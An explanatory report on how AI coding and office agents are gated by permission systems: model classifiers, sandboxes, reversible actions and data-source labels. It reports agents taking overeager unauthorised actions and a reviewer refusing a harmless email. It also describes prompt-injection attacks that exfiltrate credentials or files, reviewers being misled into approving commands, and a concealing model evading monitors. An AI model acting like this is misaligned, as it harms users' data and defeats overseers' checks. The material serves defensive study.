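Claude Code's auto mode doesn't send everything to the classifier. In March 2026, Anthropic described three tiers of tool calls.

| Tier | Tool calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching code, and actions that the user's narrow allow rules cover | They run without review |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | They run without going to the classifier, because programmers can review them through version control |
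| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tools from other developers | The classifier reviews them |

When a user enters auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as a rule covering every Python command. If these rules stayed active, the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend is incomplete. Rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval stay in force, and the harness applies them before it runs the classifier, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

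The classifier is a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6 at launch) that receives written rules, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own commentary because a claim in it, such as that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly agreed to it, might lead the classifier to approve the action. The harness also removes tool outputs, so instructions that an attacker plants in them may reach the agent but not the classifier.

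Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it do worse on a test of overeager actions, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Without tool outputs, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. Suppose the office assistant used this design and proposed deleting calendar entry 5512. The classifier would see the employee's request to cancel Friday's call, but not the calendar search that linked the call to that entry. It would be better placed to stop the fraudulent change to Hartley's refund account, even without seeing the fraudster's email. The employee never mentioned a new account number, and Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses on its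 own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The rules also require the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the earlier tool call. It can't read a script that was already in the project, because the contents reach the agent as a tool output, which the classifier doesn't see.

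According to Anthropic's August 2026 post, the classifier now receives information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it also receives the current state of that work.

### What happens after a block

The agent can continue the task after a block. The harness returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and goes back to asking the user. If Claude Code is running where it can't ask the user, the harness ends the process.

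This makes false alarms much less disruptive than if each one stopped the work, since the agent usually finds another way. The limit on blocks catches an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent treats the main agent's instructions as user messages, so a reviewer that saw only those instructions would treat everything in them as authorised by the user. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user wrote. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case planted instructions redirected it partway through. At that stage the classifier can only add a warning to the results.

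Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to Anthropic's documentation, new Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan with version 2.1.283 or later, unless a setting changes this.

### A fast filter and a slower second look

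The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter would block an action, the model gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. In March, Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
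|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 10,000 real actions by employees | 52 real actions | 1,000 generated attempts |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reviews only the actions the filter would block, so it can only overturn blocks. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the slower stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action.

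Stopping one more dangerous action by using the filter alone would add 810 needless blocks, and these would do more than cause retries because they count toward a session's limit of 20 blocks. With the filter alone, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would go back to approving requests by hand. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

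The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-positive rate on actions. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. Anthropic also took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to catch.

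Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six is correct. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. False alarms alone would produce the same figure if the classifier reviewed an average of about 26 harmless actions per session.

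### Mistaking similar consent for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

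The same failure could happen with the office assistant. If the employee asks it on Monday to delete one meeting with Hartley, and it later proposes deleting the whole series, a classifier might treat Monday's request as permission to delete the series.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that leave room for this kind of mistake, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". They wrote the requests for simulated systems that contained both the user's own jobs and similarly named ones that the agent was supposed to leave alone. For each request, they listed the items the agent was allowed to change, then checked every action that changed something against that list.

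| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 27 of 91 | 22 of 69 |
| File edits that skipped review | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval: 74% to 87%). The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it was no more likely to block an action that exceeded the user's permission than one that didn't. But in the job-cancellation tasks, it blocked half of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and about a third of the authorised ones. In another group of tasks, the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the false alarm count.

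The file edits show that the tiers can miss harmful actions, because edits inside the project folder don't go to the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the program for deleting stored files, it edited the list of stored files instead. It wasn't trying to avoid review and used the tool it had. Version control might restore the list, but it couldn't reverse what another system had done after reading the edited version.

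These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which happens much less often in ordinary work. They ran each request once, in April 2026, with an agent that is no longer current. A Claude model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

The practical benefit was small, though. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. For requests like these, the agent should ask the user which job she means, because neither the agent nor the classifier can reliably work it out.

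### Harm that a command doesn't show

Some dangerous commands match the user's request exactly. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The usual command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because the projects' build instructions differ. A classifier given only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart.

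They tested auto mode on 682 programming tasks from the SABER benchmark, where the obvious approach to each task causes some harm. They also wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
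| Claude Code with the researchers' reviewer in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |

These figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people use, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the classifier's job. The runs with no approval also used a different harness from the other two, which could explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

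The last two rows make a cleaner comparison because they used the same agent, reviewing model and harness. The researchers' reviewer, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access. It then gives the reviewing model a short report of the files the command changed, the private data it read and any connections it attempted. If the model refuses the action, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

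A stricter reviewer wouldn't have solved the problem. For each dangerous task, Wu and colleagues made a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, their reviewing model caught many of the dangerous commands but also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. When the model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe versions.

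Caper handles only shell commands, and it can undo only what happens inside the container. An office assistant's harness could try out a database update on a copy, but it can't try out an email without sending it. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who knew how Caper worked.

### Three later tests of auto mode

Anthropic's August post added evidence from real use and from outside testers. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% under manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% under auto mode. A model scored harm from 0 (something like overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code), and "serious" meant 7 or higher. Anthropic reports that auto mode did better at every severity level. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm but doesn't establish it, because users chose their own mode and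 Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions, which outsiders would need to calculate a margin of error.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more facts about the project. Apollo then ran attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

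The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets of attacks. That total somewhat overstates the improvement, because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. The gains on the unseen attacks are better evidence, since Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. Anthropic also didn't publish the change in false alarms, so part of the gain could come from blocking more actions in general.

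Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against 72 indirect prompt injections, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or financial fraud. The Claude figures cover Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with model review | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0 of 720 | 0.09% on average |
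| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence for auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode can't have prevented many more than two.

The Codex figures allow for a larger effect from the reviewer. Attacks succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than in the mode that gives the agent full access. But full access also removes the sandbox, which may account for some of the difference.

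Ten attempts at the same attack tend to end the same way, so it is safer to count 72 cases than 720. No successes in 72 cases is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% for attacks of this kind. Trajectory Labs refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would refine them against the product in use. Trajectory Labs also left out both companies' own browser protections. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the August post, which could change the comparison.

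### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. The model reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders, and a few other actions that need approval. Auto-review therefore relies on the sandbox much more than auto mode does.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | All actions except reads, edits in the project folder and those that narrow rules allow | Only actions that need approval to leave the sandbox or use certain tools and websites |
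| What it receives | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and some facts about the project | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and tool outputs |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

Codex's reviewer sees tool outputs, so it can read the email that a new account number came from. According to OpenAI, it can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool outputs and can't run checks, but an attacker has fewer ways to get text into its input. No published test compares the two approaches with the same model and tasks.

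If the reviewer rejects an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the retry with the user's approval as context, but can still reject it if the policy doesn't let users override a rejection.

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 actions that needed approval. Codex found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. OpenAI estimates that interruptions fell by a factor of about 200 overall.

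The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved themselves. It therefore rarely blocks actions that people would allow, but this figure doesn't measure its accuracy, because people approve nearly everything. Some of the actions that both approved may have been dangerous, and some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

To measure safety, the researchers used mostly synthetic cases, because real traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

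| Test | Cases caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections of all kinds, including deleting or altering data | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, where refusing any one action in a run counts | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure leaves out destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That judgment may be right for a coding agent, since much of what it deletes is easy to recreate. The 90.2% figure is more relevant to an office that worries about losing customer records.

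The 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't comparable to auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases, while Anthropic collected 52 from real work. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of the data theft cases that Anthropic generated.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using the reviewer together with a sandbox that employees can't switch off and a list of websites that Codex may contact. The company also records users' requests, approval decisions and tool results. When security software reports something unusual, another model uses these records to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do, then passes its analysis to the security team.

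### Objections to model reviewers

Vendors produced most of the favourable evidence about their own products. Anthropic ran the experiment with paid testers and commissioned the work by Trajectory Labs, and OpenAI designed its own tests. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. The independent studies by Ji and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues are less favourable, but they used unusually difficult tasks, so no independent study yet shows how often either product misses dangerous actions in ordinary work.

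A reviewer model can also be wrong because someone has misled it, and Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers got commands approved this way. OpenAI says Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and should add to a good sandbox, not replace it. OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

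Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic about catching a misaligned model. Its classifier judges actions and ignores the agent's explanations, so it can catch a model that conceals its reasons, as long as the action itself breaks a rule. If the action looks innocent and only the reasoning is suspicious, someone would have to monitor the reasoning.

Users may not know what a model reviewer will allow, or even that a model is making the decision. Michael and Roesner argue that companies often let users choose only between constant approval requests and a model they can barely control. They want products to show when and how a model decides about permissions. Codex has a visible setting for this, but the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking when its setting was "Needs approval". Model checks can also block actions the user wants. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to send a harmless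 email that imitated a prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks.

OpenAI publishes the text of Codex's review policy and lets users and companies edit it. Anthropic lets users print auto mode's default rules, add their own and name the destinations they trust. Reading these rules helps less than reading ordinary code, because a model has to interpret them. The employee could read that the reviewer blocks destructive actions and still not know whether it would stop the assistant from deleting a shared calendar entry. A deny rule is better if she needs to be sure.

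Whether a model's mistakes are acceptable also depends on what the model replaces. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks. It advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the actions are high-stakes changes to live systems, and some of its customers do. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself.

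Other customers make an exception for messages to people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. A platform manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with people for him. A coding agent rarely needs to send a message, so these exceptions seldom interrupt its users. For an office assistant that spends much of its day answering customers, the same exception would send most of its important writes back to a person for approval.

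## How can an agent ask less often without letting more harm through?

A company can avoid some approval requests by changing the action so that a mistake does little harm or the agent can't make it. This matters most for agents like the office assistant, which send messages all day and would otherwise keep asking for approval.

### Making mistakes reversible

A harness can often replace a risky action with a reversible one that does nearly the same job.

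| Design | In the office assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The assistant writes the Hartley email and the employee sends it | The customer hears nothing until she does |
| Delayed send | The mail system holds the email for ten minutes so that she can cancel it | The email goes out if she doesn't look |
| Soft delete | Friday's entry stays in the trash for 30 days | Colleagues may miss the meeting before anyone restores it |
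| Version history | The database keeps Hartley's old refund account | A refund may go to the wrong account before anyone notices |
| Staged change | The assistant edits a copy of 400 records, and the employee accepts or discards the batch | Colleagues may edit the same records in the meantime |

If nobody responds, an email behind an approval gate stays unsent, while one on a delayed send goes out. A delay therefore suits routine email better than changes to bank details.

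Reversible design reduces L in the cost rule, the loss if a wrong action runs. In the earlier example, wrongly deleting the customer database cost $100,000, and asking a tired reviewer first prevented an average loss of $5. Now suppose the company can restore the database for $200 if someone notices within 30 days, and that someone does so 95% of the time. The average cost of a wrong deletion falls to

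0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,190

and the request prevents a loss of only $0.26, about what it costs to answer. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from deletions that nobody notices, so an alert after a large deletion may be worth more than a request before it.

The stored copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. For example, an assistant that can move entries to the trash shouldn't be able to empty the trash. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the most common version control system, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also skips files the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

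An agent can sometimes undo the damage itself. YoloFS, an experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. In their test on 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one case, a command that should only have checked the code for errors had deleted two files. In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job, so Claude accepted it and left it for the user's final review. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

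YoloFS also reduced interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its completion rate was similar (99% with YoloFS, 98% without). Inside the project folder, interruptions fell from 0.8 per task to zero because YoloFS could hold those changes for later review. Outside the folder, they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. These counts exclude the user's final review, which also takes time.

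### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox sets limits in advance, so the agent needs to ask only before crossing them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, where commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved websites. The sandbox needs both limits because a hijacked agent could upload the user's private keys if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and then reach the network if file access were open.

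Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* and Wang and colleagues repeat the figure without adding new measurements. The original post doesn't give the number of users or explain how Anthropic compared their work with and without the sandbox. Anthropic calls the reduction safe, but it published no count of harmful actions in either case. The figure is reasonable evidence of fewer interruptions at one company, but it doesn't show that less harm got through.

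Zhong and colleagues' test provides some independent evidence that sandboxing reduces interruptions. Codex, which tries each command in a sandbox first, averaged 0.4 interruptions per task. But Codex and Claude Code used different models, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference between them.

If the 84% reduction held elsewhere, a session with 60 requests would drop to about ten. That would be well below the 50 requests after which testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

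A sandbox that is too strict can have the opposite effect. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox either blocked legitimate tasks or left valuable files exposed. Some products offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

A sandbox does less for the office assistant, because its emails and record updates are supposed to leave the sandbox. The company has to limit what the assistant's accounts can do instead. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. The assistant's database account could allow it to update phone numbers but not refund accounts. The fraudster's email would then fail however convincing it was, and a person would have to make the few legitimate changes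 to refund accounts.

Anthropic limits credentials in a similar way. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's real login for the code-hosting service stays outside the sandbox. The agent gets a restricted credential, and a separate program checks that the agent is changing only the permitted branch before using the real login. In Claude Cowork, an administrator or user can let the agent read and edit a folder without letting it delete anything.

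These limits work even when the user has been fooled. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. A check on the user's intent is unlikely to catch such an attack, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outside connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft.

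Anthropic isolates Cowork more strictly than Claude Code because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared. But a company's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live.

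### Approving a plan or a limited grant

Suppose the office closes on Friday and the assistant has to cancel 12 calls. If it asks before each deletion and each email, the employee gets 24 requests. It could instead show her the list of calls and the text of the email, and ask once.

Wang and colleagues describe two systems that ask the user to approve a plan. ACE, a research design, asks for approval of an outline of the task. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Rejection rates in Claude Code suggest that people may also read plans more closely than single commands.

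A question at the start can also prevent requests later. Wang and colleagues cite a study of vaguely specified programming tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved success by up to 74%. If the assistant asks before it starts which Hartley contact the employee means, she is still thinking about the task and can answer easily.

But the employee approves a plan before the assistant carries it out, and the facts can change in between. If she approves the cancellations at nine and a customer emails at ten to move a call to Monday, the assistant may still cancel it. The plan may also leave out details that matter. "Reply to each customer" doesn't specify what the replies will contain, so a planted instruction could change them while the assistant still follows the plan.

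The harness can narrow this gap by enforcing limits on the grant in code. The employee's approval might cover only the 12 listed calls, the contacts already in the customer database and the text she saw, and expire at five o'clock. The harness would request approval again if someone had edited a calendar entry since she approved the plan, or if the assistant tried to change the text. Adding conditions makes the grant safer but brings back some of the requests it was meant to replace.

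A grant should also describe an effect rather than a command. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex's offers to stop asking were often too broad or so specific that the same command would never come up again. YoloFS attaches permission to a file or folder, so the same rule applies whichever command the agent uses.

Even a narrow permission can allow more than the person intended. Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. A third party reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that service to an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the current session's token. It concludes that approving a website means approving everything an agent can do there.

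A tool's behavior can also change after the user approves it. Anthropic notes that this may happen at any time with a tool on someone else's server, whereas a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it on the same version. Michael and Roesner found two research systems that make the problem worse by updating their rules after a user allows or refuses an action, without giving the user a way to prevent or reverse the update. An employee who once let the assistant email a supplier may not want it to do so next year.

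### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which powers an agent can combine. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three powers in a session:

- processing untrusted content
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside

An agent that needs all three powers should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta's rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but widens the third power from outside communication to include any change the agent makes. Deleting a calendar entry therefore counts, even if the agent sends no message.

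The office assistant has all three powers, so the company could remove any one of them.

| Power removed | What the assistant can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Handle email from a short list of trusted senders | It can't serve new customers, and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text |
| Private data | Answer strangers using public information | It can't look up a customer's record |
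| Changes and outside messages | Read everything and write drafts | The employee has to send every reply |

An agent can also give up one power to gain another during a session. For example, the assistant could research a supplier on the web, then lose its outside connection before opening the customer database. It couldn't email anyone for the rest of the session, but it could still write a report for the employee.

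The rule is easy to check when a company sets up an agent, and it doesn't depend on detecting attacks. Meta illustrates it with hypothetical agents and reports no measurements of how much harm it prevents or how much work it blocks.

Meta's rule also does little to prevent the agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent could have deleted the live database with only two of the three powers, access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges. It also warns that a user may blindly approve a request, so supervision alone doesn't make an agent with all three powers safe.

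### Tracking where each value came from

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session because untrusted text might influence anything the agent does. A more precise approach labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before a write.

In the Hartley case, the harness would label the new account number as untrusted when the assistant read the fraudster's email. The label would stay with the number if the assistant copied the number into a note or passed it to another tool. When the assistant tried to update the refund account, ordinary code would apply a rule that account numbers must come from the employee or the customer database. The harness would refuse the update without deciding whether the email looked suspicious.

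FIDES, a 2025 research system, labels each input by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The confidentiality label can stop an agent from sending a customer list to an outsider, even by mistake. Wang and colleagues report that FIDES blocked every prompt injection in its benchmark tests.

CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading. One model plans the task from the user's request without seeing untrusted content. Another model extracts details from that content but can't call tools. Before each call, the software checks whether the data involved may go to that tool. A planted email can still supply a false detail but can't add a step to the plan.

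This protection makes some tasks harder. The assistant can plan "email the Hartley contact that Friday's call is off" in advance, but it can't fully plan "deal with this morning's customer email" without knowing what the emails ask for. Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of its test tasks with provable security. They don't give the completion rate without CaMeL, which a company would need to work out how many fewer tasks the assistant completes with the protection.

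Labels can also spread too far. If an assistant reads one stranger's email and then summarizes the whole inbox, a cautious system treats the entire summary as untrusted, and later writes that use any part of it may need approval. Another research design passes on a label only when the labelled data actually influences the result. According to Wang and colleagues, this design agreed with the cautious method in more than 85% of cases and labelled much less data as untrusted, but it lost the cautious method's guarantee.

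*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that considers the rules as it plans. An assistant that knows it can't use an account number from an email could look for the number in the customer database instead of proposing an update that the harness would refuse. On two benchmarks, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks and relied less on people than earlier systems that enforced the same rules without planning around them.

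Michael and Roesner still classify PRUDENTIA as demanding for users, because on every query it asks them about overriding its default rules. This doesn't contradict the finding that it asks less often than its predecessors, since it can do that and still ask a lot. PRUDENTIA's designers also want better approval screens that use the labels to show people where data came from.

Labels can't correct a user's mistaken instruction. If the employee names the wrong customer, the system still labels the name as trusted. A fraudster's prompt would also be labeled as trusted if she pasted it into the chat and the system treated all her text as her own.

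### Why products lag behind the research

Wang and colleagues found eight papers on labels for trust and data sources, but none of the 21 products they examined used such labels as of April 2026. They suggest that users readily judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think of data as trusted or untrusted. They doubt that effort is the main reason, because products hadn't adopted the designs that require little labelling either.

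That explanation is plausible for labels that users must set themselves, but in many of the research designs, developers or administrators assign the labels. A company can forbid refunds to accounts that come from email even if its employees don't understand labels. Technical drawbacks probably matter too, since a company has to write rules for every tool and the protection makes agents less flexible. CaMeL and FIDES were also only about a year old when Wang and colleagues did their survey.

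The zero also depends on their decision to count only labels that users can see or set, which excluded Salesforce's internal data labels. They relied on public documentation, which may not mention everything a product does. Some products track sources in a narrower way that doesn't need a general labelling system. OpenAI checks whether a web address was already public before its agents load it, and Cowork checks whose token a request carries.

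The survey found five papers on intent anchoring, which means checking an agent's actions against the user's request, but no products that did it. This zero is harder to accept than its other one, because by the end of April 2026 two of the surveyed products were making checks of this kind, Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review.

The survey may have missed these features because they were so new. Wang and colleagues also describe intent anchoring as requiring no security decision from the user, whereas a user may have to turn on a model reviewer. But both check actions in much the same way, and Michael and Roesner's later review describes model reviewers in both companies' products.

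Two of the leading companies were already handing approvals to models, which further weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that the survey shows people are more reliable than automation. Wang and colleagues' argument about missing information is stronger, because no reviewer, however capable, can know which of two Hartley contacts the employee meant if she didn't say.

None of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed met all three of their criteria: requiring little effort from users, stating rules precisely and enforcing them with predictable code. Twelve enforced rules predictably, but none had a mathematical proof that its enforcement code worked correctly.
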